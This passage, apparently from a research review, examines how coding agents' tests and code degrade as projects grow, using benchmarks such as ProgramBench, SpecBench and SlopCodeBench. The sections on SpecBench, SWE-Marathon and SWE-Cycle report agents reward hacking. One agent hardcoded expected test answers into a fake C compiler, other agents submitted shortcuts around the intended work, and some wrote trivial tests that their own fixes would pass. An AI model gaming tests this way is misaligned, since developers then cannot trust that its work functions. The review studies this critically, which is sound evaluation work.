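Results from everyday use look similar. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined 114,134 accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) from 391 Java repositories between January 2025 and April 2026. Within each repository, it compared changes that involved a coding agent with changes that showed no trace of one, adjusting for the size of the change. In the 95 repositories that the researchers could build, they found no difference in how much of the changed code the tests covered.

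Agent-supported changes did less well when a pull request contained only tests. Their tests covered 11.1 percentage points less of the classes they exercised, although this figure comes from just 11 repositories. Milanese and colleagues did not compare large projects with small ones, and developers worked on these changes alongside the agents. The result therefore describes an agent making a limited change with human help, which is much easier than testing a whole project alone.

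The benchmark *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, May 2026) varied the size of the job while keeping the projects the same. It used 489 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from open-source repositories. In one setting, the agent received a working installation and the correct fix, and only had to write tests for it. In the other, it received only the repository and the issue, and had to install the software, write the fix and write the tests in one session.

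A second agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, graded the tests in two ways. For the static score, it read them and judged whether the assertions were meaningful and whether they covered the main scenarios in the official tests. For the dynamic score, it ran them to check that they failed for the right reason without the fix and passed with it.

| Model | Static score, tests only | Static score, whole job | Dynamic score, tests only | Dynamic score, whole job |
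|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 68.6% | 85.8% | 81.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 85.9% | 70.4% | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4% | 66.0% | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.8% | 56.2% | 82.4% | 71.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 72.9% | 56.3% | 76.9% | 74.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 52.7% | 26.4% | 55.1% | 35.8% |

The static score fell for all six models, by 8 to 26 points. The paper states that test generation got worse on every metric, but GPT-5.4's dynamic score rose by 5 points and GLM-5.1's stayed the same. Guan and colleagues think that the agents finished quickly by writing trivial tests that their own fix would pass. That would explain how the dynamic score could rise or stay the same while the static score fell, since an agent that writes both the fix and the tests can easily make them agree, even when the tests cover only one simple case.

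The agents also wrote less when given the whole job than they did in total across the three tasks done separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a median of 11,000 tokens for the whole job, while its medians for the separate tasks add up to about 15,800. Some of the reduction is legitimate, because an agent that has just fixed a bug already knows the code. But cutting testing short would also reduce the number of tokens.

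Because the same 489 issues appear in both settings, differences between projects can't explain the drop. The grades, particularly the static ones, depend on a language model's judgement. Human annotators agreed with the grading agent in more than 95% of the cases they checked, although they could see its verdicts for at least the separate tasks. The models are also a generation or more behind those in the autumn studies.

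### Newer models

The most recent scores come from the test-writing part of Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a leaderboard that adds new models as companies release them. This part has 90 tasks from 11 large production codebases, including mail servers and storage systems. Each task describes untested behaviour, and the agent has to find the relevant code and write the missing tests.

The agent's new tests must all pass, and each must fail when the evaluators remove the code it is supposed to check. A language model then compares the tests with a list of required cases from human experts, and the agent fails the task if any case is missing.

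| Agent and model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 62.2% |
| mini-swe-agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 50.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.7% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 5 to 7 points, so Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 could be chance, but the improvement over Opus 4.6 is clearly real. The page's introduction, which puts the top models below 45%, predates these results. The scores show that agents have become much better at testing parts of large codebases, but Scale Labs does not break the scores down by project size, so we can't tell whether the difference between small and large projects has narrowed.

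Missing cases were the most common reason for failure in Scale Labs' analysis of earlier models, ahead of tests that broke the other rules. This fits TestSuiteBench, where most of the agents' tests were correct and faults went undetected because no test tried the right input. Opus 5 also beats GPT-6 Astra on both benchmarks, and Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol. Of these experiments, only the 240-project study compared the same agents' tests on small, medium and large projects, and it did not include Fable 5.1 or Astra.

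## Does the code that models write also fail more often as it grows?

Researchers knew by 2024 that models get fewer programming problems right when the solutions are longer. Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, gave seven models Python problems from three benchmarks and ran the answers against unit tests. The models solved 67.9% of the problems in the set with the shortest human solutions, which averaged 6 lines. They solved 9.4% of the competition problems, where human solutions averaged 34 lines, and GPT-4, the best of the seven, solved 36.0%. Length doesn't fully explain these differences, since two other sets had solutions averaging 10 and 11 lines, but the models solved 44.4% of one and 64.8% of the other. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *PROBE*, studied difficulty instead of length and found that six small or older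 models solved far fewer problems as difficulty increased. Agents now write programs hundreds of times longer than these solutions, and the 2026 benchmarks show a similar decline at that scale.

### Rebuilding programs of different sizes

In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild 200 open-source programs, given only each program's documentation and a compiled copy that they could run but not read. The new program had to behave like the original but could be written in any programming language. The agents had no internet access. The originals range from 212 lines to 2.7 million, with a median of 8,635, and include small terminal utilities as well as the video converter FFmpeg. Held-out tests, a median of 770 per program, check whether the new program produces the same results as the original.

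To compare small programs with large ones, the researchers gave each program a difficulty score:

$$\text{difficulty} = \log_{10}(\text{lines of code}) + \log_{10}(1 + \text{dependencies}) - 2$$

A dependency is an outside library that the program needs to run. A 212-line program with three dependencies scores 2.33 + 0.60 − 2 = 0.93, and a program ten times as long with the same dependencies scores 1.93. Programs that score below 2 count as easy, and those that score 4 or above count as hard. The table gives the average share of held-out tests passed for six of the nine models.

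| Model | Easy (28 programs) | Medium (143) | Hard (29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 53.3% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.8% | 52.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.1% | 48.8% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.9% | 39.9% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9% | 37.7% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 21.3% | 15.9% | 11.0% |

All nine models did worse on medium programs than on easy ones, and worse still on hard ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored two thirds lower on hard programs than on easy ones.

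The formula combines length with dependencies, so the table can't show how much of the fall comes from length alone. Going from no dependencies to nine raises the score by the same amount as a tenfold increase in lines. The researchers found no list of dependencies for 22 programs with unusual build systems and counted their dependencies as zero, which probably put some of them in too low a group.

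The share of tests passed is also a generous measure, because a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw, as Yang and colleagues warn. None of the nine models passed every test for any program. Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. Counting only programs that pass every test shows no trend with size, because every model scores zero at every size.

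The agents also wrote much less code than the original developers. Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals, and 85% were shorter than the program they copied. Some of the difference is harmless, since Python, the agents' most common choice, usually needs fewer lines than C. But the agents also chose to stop in 98.1% of runs, well before the limit of six hours or 1,000 steps. GPT-5.4 made an average of 16 model calls per program and typically wrote nearly all of its code in one edit. Stopping early may therefore explain part of the low scores on large programs, but probably not most of it, because runs with more steps scored only slightly higher (a correlation of 0.27).

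Newer models do better. Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, reported in May that GPT-5.5 was the first model to fully solve a task. In the autumn experiment by Egashira and colleagues, which used programs from the same collection, the best models passed more than 90% of the reference tests. Those models were newer, but they also had a detailed specification instead of having to discover the program's behaviour by experiment, so it isn't clear how much each change helped. Many of the earlier failures may have happened because the agent never discovered some of the program's behaviour.

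### Passing the visible tests and failing the held-out ones

A developer who hands a project to an agent usually provides some tests, and the agent works until they pass. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much passing those tests overstates the quality of the finished program. Its 30 tasks are mostly systems software, with reference solutions ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000.

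The agent receives a written specification, some skeleton code and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. The held-out tests combine those features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can select rows, join two tables and group the results, and a held-out test would do all three in one query. The main measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

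$$\text{gap} = \text{visible pass rate} - \text{held-out pass rate}$$

One agent's database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

The researchers ran Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.6), Codex (with GPT-5.2-Codex) and the open-source agent OpenCode (with several other models) about 2,000 times in total. Visible scores were close to 100% for both strong and weak models, but held-out scores varied widely, and weaker models had larger gaps between the two.

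The gap also grew with program size. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to its 90th percentile, the value that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, and found that it rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest program is about 73 times as long as the smallest, so the line predicts an increase of about 50 points over the whole range. The worst gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those above 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one.

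The 27-point figure is for the 90th percentile, so this trend describes bad runs better than typical ones, although the average gap also grew with size. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), and some small programs had larger gaps than some large ones. The evidence on size comes from only about 30 programs, however many times each task was repeated, so anything unusual about the few largest, such as the kernel or the C compiler, strongly affects the slope.

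The small and large tasks also differ in how thoroughly they are tested. Both come with about 50 visible tests on average, or roughly ten per thousand lines for the small programs and one per thousand for the large ones. The gap may therefore widen partly because the visible tests check a smaller share of what a large program does, and not only because the program is longer. The result is still relevant to real projects, where tests often fail to keep pace with the code.

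Giving the agents more attempts didn't close the gap. In these experiments, an outer program repeatedly prompted the agent for a new version, ran the visible tests and selected which version to build on. The researchers tried three selection strategies. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and in several settings it grew in the later steps. For Claude Code, it was between 43 and 48 points with all three strategies.

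### Reward hacking or features that don't work together?

Zhao and colleagues call this gap the "reward hacking gap". Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure that stands in for a goal without achieving the goal. They argue that the specification already requires the features to work together and states that people will use them that way, so an honest solution should pass both sets of tests. They take any positive gap as a sign that the agent optimized for the visible set.

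Some runs clearly fit this description. In one attempt at the C compiler, the agent stored the expected answers to the visible tests instead of compiling anything. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the outer program selected the fake compiler because its visible score was higher. Selecting by visible score can therefore reward cheating even if the agent rarely cheats.

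Most of the gap seems to come from the agent building each feature separately or missing edge cases. When the researchers sorted the generated programs by type of failure, these problems were much more common than deliberate exploits, which were rare. In the database with the 65-point gap, the grouping code couldn't find columns from a joined table because the two features had no common record of the columns. The researchers write that this was not deliberate reward hacking, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that counts every positive gap as reward hacking.

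It is easy to get a large gap without any gaming. Suppose three features each work in the simple case that the visible tests try, but fail independently in one in ten of the situations that arise when they are combined. The visible score is 100%. A test that needs all three passes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the gap is 27 points even though the agent did nothing dishonest. (Larger programs also have many more possible combinations of features.)

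The paper's own case study supports this reading. Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier written a 186,000-line C compiler, which its developers checked against the test suite of an established compiler, GCC. The compiler was never optimized on SpecBench's visible tests, so its score on them can't come from gaming. There was still a gap of 14.5 points, with the compiler passing 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that a C compiler should reject and this one accepted. Of the task's 299 held-out tests, 61 check for such rejections, so the held-out tests don't only combine features from the visible ones.

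A gap of zero doesn't guarantee honesty or quality either, because a program that doesn't work at all fails both sets of tests and so has no gap.

A further experiment suggests that the cause varies from task to task. The researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the held-out tests unchanged. If agents could make the features work together but had lacked a reason to, the gap should have shrunk. It did shrink on the database task, from 35 points to 9, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. The original tests apparently gave the agent too little guidance on the database, while on the compiler the agent probably couldn't satisfy all the requirements at once. Weaker models have larger gaps, which also suggests a lack of ability, since they have no obvious advantage at gaming tests.

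Examining what agents do is a better way to find out how often they deliberately cheat than comparing two scores. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE-Marathon* for 1,300 attempts at 20 very large tasks, such as porting a 70,000-line Java program to Rust or building a working copy of the chat service Slack. They used a language model to help read the record of each attempt and look for shortcuts. In 13.8% of attempts the agent at least explored a way around the intended work, and in 10.2% it handed in a result that contained one. None of these results passed, because the benchmark has several layers of checks. The rate varied by model, from 26.0% of attempts for GPT-5.5 to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are minimums, since some shortcuts leave no trace.

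In a sample of 526 failed attempts, 41.6% failed because the code didn't work, 31.4% ran out of time and 15.4% involved reward hacking. Reward hacking is common enough that evaluators have to guard against it, but most of the failures had other causes. "Reward hacking gap" is therefore a misleading name for the SpecBench measure, which shows how much the visible tests overstate the quality of the program, whatever the reason.

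### Longer attempts at the same task

The overall results of Desai and colleagues show that agents still struggled with very large jobs in the first half of 2026. Experts would need an estimated 40 to 400 hours for each task, and none of the 13 combinations of agent and model completed more than 30% of its attempts. These low success rates don't show that agents fail more often as code grows, however, because all the tasks are demanding and they differ in much more than size.

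To test whether longer attempts fail more often, the researchers ranked the attempts within each task by the total number of tokens the model read and wrote. The fifth with the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, and the fifth with the most succeeded 8.3%. Each fifth contains at most 260 attempts, so a difference of 3 percentage points could easily be chance.

Other signs of trouble in long attempts are clearer. With Claude Code, the success rate fell from 41.9% for attempts with little repetition to 3.2% for those with the longest runs of identical consecutive actions. Another agent, Terminus 2, summarizes its earlier work when the record gets too long for the model. All 71 scored attempts in which it did this failed, while 8.9% of the others succeeded. At that rate, about six of the 71 should have succeeded, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But cause and effect are hard to separate,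 because an agent that is stuck for reasons other than length will also repeat itself, use more tokens and need more summaries.

### Adding features to the same program

The benchmarks so far judge a program once, when the agent says it is finished. Real software changes repeatedly, and each change has to fit the existing code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, March 2026, since revised) has agents extend their own programs over several rounds, called checkpoints. It contains 36 problems with a total of 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the code it wrote before, but no record of its earlier reasoning. It never sees the tests.

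In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files and simple text patterns. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then patterns that match code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that writes its first version only for Python has to rework it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

A checkpoint counts as strictly solved if the program passes every test for the new requirements and all the earlier ones. GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, strictly solving 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%), and no model solved any problem from beginning to end. GPT-5.5 solved 28.1% of checkpoints when tests from earlier checkpoints didn't count, and 66.8% when only the core tests did, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows directly. Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher on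 the core tests, with 67.3%. The main features therefore usually worked, and the failures were mostly in less obvious cases or in older features.

Results got worse as the programs grew. Averaged over the models, the share of checkpoints that passed all core tests fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. Core tests cover only the newest requirements, so the drop is not just old failures being counted again. The pass rate on error-handling tests also fell, from 80.1% to 62.2%, but on the more exhaustive functionality tests it fell only from 62.7% to 57.7%.

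The growing program is only one possible reason for this decline. Later requirements may also be harder. For example, matching the structure of code is more difficult than matching text. The researchers also gave an agent zero for all remaining checkpoints if it crashed, which lowered the later scores. Giving agents the same new requirement in a small program and a large one would better isolate the effect of program size.

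### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the structure of the code changed. Their first measure, structural erosion, captures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. Each function f gets a "mass" based on its cyclomatic complexity, CC, and its length in source lines, SLOC:

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity is above 10:

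$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\text{mass of functions with CC} > 10}{\text{mass of all functions}}$$

The price function from the first section has a complexity of 4 and is 9 lines long, so its mass is 4 × 3 = 12. Suppose the program also contains a checkout function that has a complexity of 9 and is 36 lines long, so its mass is 9 × 6 = 54. Neither function is above the cutoff, so erosion is 0.

The shop then wants to accept gift vouchers, which takes three more decisions. If the agent adds 13 lines to the checkout function, that function's complexity rises to 12, its length to 49 lines and its mass to 12 × 7 = 84. Erosion is now 84 / (84 + 12), or 0.88. If the agent writes a separate 16-line voucher function, with a complexity of 4 and a mass of 16, erosion stays at 0. A weakness of the measure is that in a small program, a single function crossing the cutoff can move the score across almost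 its whole range, as it does here.

The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

$$\text{verbosity} = \frac{\text{lines that are flagged as wasteful, duplicated or both}}{\text{lines of code}}$$

A line counts once even if it is both. To find wasteful lines, the researchers wrote 137 rules for patterns such as a variable that the code uses only once.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts at a problem, and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard way of reading command-line options with handwritten code, and repeated almost the same pair of branches for seven options.

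For comparison, the researchers measured up to 30 versions from the history of each of 473 Python repositories, ranging from hobby projects to major frameworks.

| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Increase in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Increase in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
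| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

The agents' code averaged twice the erosion of the human code and 2.3 times the verbosity. These averages are more informative than the growth rates, because a "step" means different things in the two columns. For an agent it is a new set of requirements, and for a repository it is the interval between two sampled versions, which may contain any amount of work. The humans were also building different software, often with reviewers who could reject messy changes. The researchers based some of their rules for wasteful code on habits seen in agents, so the verbosity score, unlike the erosion score, may be biased against agents.

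### Asking for better code

The figures for agents come from a plain prompt whose only instruction is to write a program that fully meets the specification. Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts with three OpenAI models. In the "anti-slop" prompt, they tell the agent to avoid oversized functions, deep nesting, needless checks and similar faults. In the "plan-first" prompt, they tell it to plan before coding, write a simple solution, check it and then tidy up the code.

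| Model | Prompt | Strictly solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plain | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
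| GPT-5.5 | Plain | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

Both prompts made the code cleaner for all three models. The anti-slop prompt cut GPT-5.5's erosion by more than half, from 0.49 to 0.21, and brought both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 below the human average of 0.34. The twofold difference between agents and humans therefore exists partly because the agents were asked only for working code. In most cases, quality started at a better level but still declined from one checkpoint to the next. The exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, where the code improved over the course of a problem.

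Cleaner code didn't pass more tests. Neither prompt raised any model's strict solve rate, and the anti-slop prompt reduced the number of checkpoints GPT-5.5 strictly solved from 29 to 18. The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12%.

The correlations across checkpoints are consistent with this. Erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.018). The number of lines of code had a weak one (−0.212), so longer programs were somewhat more likely to fail at the next checkpoint, although length accounts for less than 5% of the variation in pass rate. Length was more strongly correlated with the cost of the next checkpoint (0.502). The benchmark has at most eight checkpoints per problem, which may be too few for badly organized code to cause many failures.

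## Is size itself the cause, or something that comes with it?

Most of the declines described so far come from comparing short functions with different, longer functions, or small projects with different, larger ones. Long programs differ from short ones in many ways besides length, so these comparisons can't show that length itself causes the decline.

### What grows along with length

A longer program usually contains more decisions, so a test suite has more branches to cover. It also tends to depend on more libraries and more of the project's own code, which a model has to take into account before it can set up a test. More of the code is specific to one project and unlike the model's training data.

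Longer programs also tend to solve harder problems. *Benchmarking the Titans* (2026) compared the code that different models wrote for the same tasks on Microsoft's .NET platform. The cyclomatic complexity of their solutions correlated fairly well, at 0.63 to 0.69 between pairs of models, so when one model wrote complex code for a task, the others usually did too. Task difficulty therefore explains much of the code's complexity.

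Any of these factors could produce a decline that looks like an effect of length. Suppose a model covers 90% of the branches in familiar kinds of function and 40% in unfamiliar ones, regardless of length. If most short functions are familiar and most long ones are not, the model's average coverage will be lower on long functions.

| Invented example | Familiar (90% covered) | Unfamiliar (40% covered) | Average coverage |
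|---|---|---|---|
| 100 short functions | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 100 long functions | 20 | 80 | 50% |

Average coverage is 30 points lower for the long functions, although length has no effect. Familiarity is a confounder here, meaning it is linked to length and also affects coverage. Comparing familiar functions only with other familiar functions would show that length isn't the cause, because coverage would be 90% at both lengths. But researchers can make this comparison only if they can measure familiarity, and people outside the AI companies rarely know exactly what a model was trained on.

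Mohammadi Esfahani (2026), in *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, asked two models to predict what 300 Python functions would return. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was right 93.52% of the time for functions of low complexity and 52.78% for functions of high complexity, and a Llama model's accuracy fell from 87.04% to 47.22%. The two groups contain different functions, which may also differ in length, difficulty and familiarity, so complexity may not be the only cause of the drops.

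Measuring a possible confounder helps only if researchers then hold it constant. In *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (2026), models translated Python programs into TLA+, a language for describing how a system can behave. Fewer translations ran successfully when the Python code had higher complexity, deeper loops or more variables. The researchers had a difficulty rating for some of the problems, but they grouped the results by each measure separately. They would have to compare simple and complex programs with the same difficulty rating to find out whether complex code is harder to translate or just comes from harder problems.

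A measure of complexity can also reflect little more than code length. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) examined 52 possible complexity measures for software with a built-in language model. Once the researchers controlled for code size, 42 of the measures added no further information. However, this result is about one kind of software, not the mistakes models make when they write tests.

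### Functions whose tests were already public

CodeLlama-7B's branch coverage differs by about 40 points between TestEval's puzzles and ULT's real-world functions of the same complexity, which is the clearest sign that something other than complexity matters. The ULT functions run on their own, so missing project code can't explain the gap. But they often use libraries for files, tables or logging, while puzzle solutions mostly work on plain numbers, strings and lists.

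Huang and colleagues suspected that models had memorized tests. To check, they built a companion benchmark, PLT, from the functions with public tests, which they had kept out of ULT. The table shows averages over the same twelve models.

| Measure | ULT (no public tests found) | PLT (includes public tests) |
|---|---|---|
| First test is correct | 12.69% | 48.42% |
| Branch coverage after one test | 17.48% | 20.20% |
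| Branch coverage after five tests | 30.22% | 40.07% |

After five tests, branch coverage is almost 10 points higher on PLT. The true gap may be larger, because the paper's methods section describes PLT as all 18,169 functions, including the 3,909 in ULT. If so, coverage on the 14,260 functions with public tests alone would be

$$\frac{18{,}169 \times 40.07 - 3{,}909 \times 30.22}{14{,}260} \approx 42.8\%$$

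which is 12.6 points above ULT. (The introduction, however, describes PLT as only the functions with public tests.) Differences in complexity don't explain the gap. Among functions with a complexity of 10 to 20, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B covers over 55% of branches on PLT and around 40% on ULT.

The first test a model writes covers almost as many branches on ULT as on PLT, but is nearly four times as likely to be correct on PLT. Having seen similar tests seems to help a model mostly with the oracle. The advantage in coverage appears in later tests, perhaps because remembered tests also supply a wider range of inputs.

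The gap between the two collections is good evidence that familiarity or some other property of the code matters at equal complexity, but weaker evidence that memorized tests are the reason. Huang and colleagues argue that leaked tests must explain the gap because the collections differ only in whether the tests were public. But developers don't choose at random which functions to test. A function with public tests may come from a better-maintained project, have a clearer purpose or exist in many copies, and all of these would help a model that had never seen the tests. The researchers also searched for tests by function name, so a function with a common name could count as leaked because someone had tested a different function with the same name.

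The benchmark's mutation scores also favour PLT, by 50.80% to 40.21%, but they are hard to trust. The researchers report that their sample contained all the ULT functions plus 1,000 others. For one model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, the published scores would then require an impossible mutation score of about 121% on those 1,000 functions.

### One-line changes to working programs

A more controlled way to study familiarity is to take a program that a model can already test and change it slightly. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) did this in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, using Java and Python programs from CodeNet, a public collection of solutions to programming problems. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, first wrote tests for the original programs. The researchers kept only programs for which all of a model's tests passed, choosing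 equal numbers from four length bands.

They then made 22,374 altered versions and asked for new tests in a fresh session each time. Some edits changed the program's behaviour, usually in a single line, such as by turning a plus into a minus or making a loop stop one step early. Other edits kept the behaviour the same and only renamed variables, changed comments or inserted code that does nothing. These affected 2.4 lines on average.

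| Version of the program | Tests that pass | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Tests written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 79.3% | 76.1% | 13.2 |
| Edited, same behaviour | 78.9% | 73.7% | 69.2% | 12.1 |
| Edited, different behaviour | 66.5% | 67.4% | 60.6% | 13.9 |

A one-line change in behaviour cut average branch coverage by 15.5 points while leaving the program almost exactly as long as before.

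Part of the drop is probably an artefact of how the researchers chose the programs. A model's tests vary from one attempt to the next, and the researchers kept a program only if the model's first attempt was perfect. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to try 2,155 Python programs to find 100 that qualified. It presumably tests some of those 100 reliably, but it must have been lucky with others, and it would fail on some of these in a second attempt even with the code unchanged. Haroon and colleagues don't report a second attempt on the unchanged programs, so the size of this effect is unknown.

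The edits that preserve behaviour are a partial control, because those programs went through the same selection. The two kinds of edit still differ by 8.6 points in branch coverage and 12.4 points in the share of tests that pass. Some of that difference may be mechanical, since changing a condition or a loop can make part of a program crash or become unreachable.

The models wrote 119,163 tests for programs with changed behaviour, and 23,977 of them failed. Of those failed tests, 99% ran the changed code and passed on the original program. For example, one program reads a number n and then n strings, and counts how many different strings there are. The researchers changed it to read only n − 1 strings. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and expected 10, but the changed program returns 9.

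Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models rely on patterns from training instead of reasoning about the code. Memorization is a plausible explanation, since CodeNet is public and its problems are well known. But a model could make the same mistake with a program it had never seen. If everything else in the code suggests that it counts all n strings, n − 1 looks like a bug, and a model that infers the programmer's intention will give 10 as the expected result. The edits closely resemble mutants, and mutation testing would count these failing tests as successes, but here they count as failures because the models were supposed to treat the altered code as correct.

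Repeating the experiment with unpublished programs would help show whether the models were remembering or guessing. If they still wrote tests for the original behaviour, they must have inferred it from the rest of the code. Either explanation could contribute to the decline on large projects, where less of the code follows a well-known pattern and there are more local rules that a model can't guess.

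### Does length or complexity predict failure better?

If length were the main cause of failure, it should predict a model's mistakes better than complexity does. *Code Comprehension in LLMs* (Hiremath, 2026), a master's thesis at Saarland University, compared the two on 88 Kotlin snippets, newly written to reduce the risk that the model had seen them before. It tested DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, a small open-weight model that is several years old.

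The model had to answer questions about how data and control move through each snippet, such as listing every place where the code stores a value, linking each stored value to the places that later use it, and predicting the snippet's output. Hiremath scored each answer by its overlap with the correct one, kept the best of five attempts, and calculated rank correlations between the scores and the code's length and complexity. A negative correlation means that scores tend to fall as length or complexity rises.

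| Task | Correlation with lines of code | Correlation with cyclomatic complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Find where values are stored | −0.42 | not significant |
| Find where values are used | −0.49 | not significant |
| Find function calls | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| Divide the code into straight-line blocks | −0.39 | −0.30 |
| Find where each block starts | −0.35 | −0.39 |
| Find where each block ends | −0.54 | −0.45 |
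| Link stored values to their later uses | −0.28 | not significant |
| Find the lines that affect a given value | −0.29 | −0.14 |
| Predict the output | not significant | −0.18 |

Lines of code is the more consistent predictor, with a significant correlation on eight of the nine tasks. The exception is predicting the output, which usually takes only a short answer. Most of the tasks require a list, and a longer snippet needs a longer list, which gives the model more chances to leave something out or make a mistake. The length of the answer may therefore explain some of the correlation with the length of the code. That would matter for test writing too, because a thorough test suite for a long program is itself long.

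The comparison also favours length because, as Hiremath acknowledges, the snippets' complexity averaged only 5 and didn't vary much. A measure that barely varies can't predict much, even if it's important, so the thesis doesn't show that complexity is harmless.

Across a wider range of coding tasks and models, success mostly correlates negatively with both measures, but often weakly. For two open models writing code, for example, the correlations between complexity and success are between −0.11 and −0.17, so complexity accounts for less than 3% of the variation in success. A few correlations are positive, mainly on tasks where the models nearly always fail. With so few successes, one or two long programs that a model happens to get right can reverse the sign.

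Length and complexity therefore describe average results over many programs better than they predict whether a model will succeed on a particular piece of code, which neither does reliably.

### An experiment that would isolate length

The direct way to isolate length is to add text to a program without changing its behaviour. A researcher could pad the nine-line price function from the first section to 90 and 900 lines with comments, log messages and unused calculations, but no new decisions. A model would then write tests for each version, including several sets for the original to show how much its results vary by chance. If the researcher counted only the original branches and mutants, all versions would have the same maximum score. A fall in the score would then have to come from the added text. Trying several kinds of padding would show whether the amount of text matters or only what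 it contains.

Some of Haroon and colleagues' edits come close to this on a very small scale by inserting an empty loop, an always-true condition or an "else" that does nothing. Average branch coverage fell by 6.9 points across all the edits that preserved behaviour. But those edits also include misleading names and comments, an always-true condition can add a branch outcome that no test can reach, and the selection problem applies here as well. The edits are also too short to show the effect of hundreds of extra lines. Length can hardly explain why adding a single unused parameter had one of the largest effects, reducing the average number of tests from 13.2 to 8.1 and line coverage to 65.7%.

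In *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) made much bigger changes. Their tool, GeneBench, rewrites the programs in four existing benchmarks so that they do the same thing in a more complicated way. In one example, it turned a short text-processing function into a program with two files, a second thread and calls to scientific libraries whose results it never uses. Thirteen models predicted inputs and outputs, translated code and repaired bugs. Their performance fell by 35.2% on average, with drops ranging from 14.9% to 60.5%.

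This is strong evidence that the form of a program matters even when its behaviour doesn't change. It is weak evidence about length, because the tool adds nesting, dependencies and unusual constructs at the same time. The tool is also designed to limit the number of lines, since it counts a high number as a sign of poor readability. Unfamiliarity probably contributes too, since the average drop was only 17% after Chen and colleagues trained models on examples of rewritten programs.

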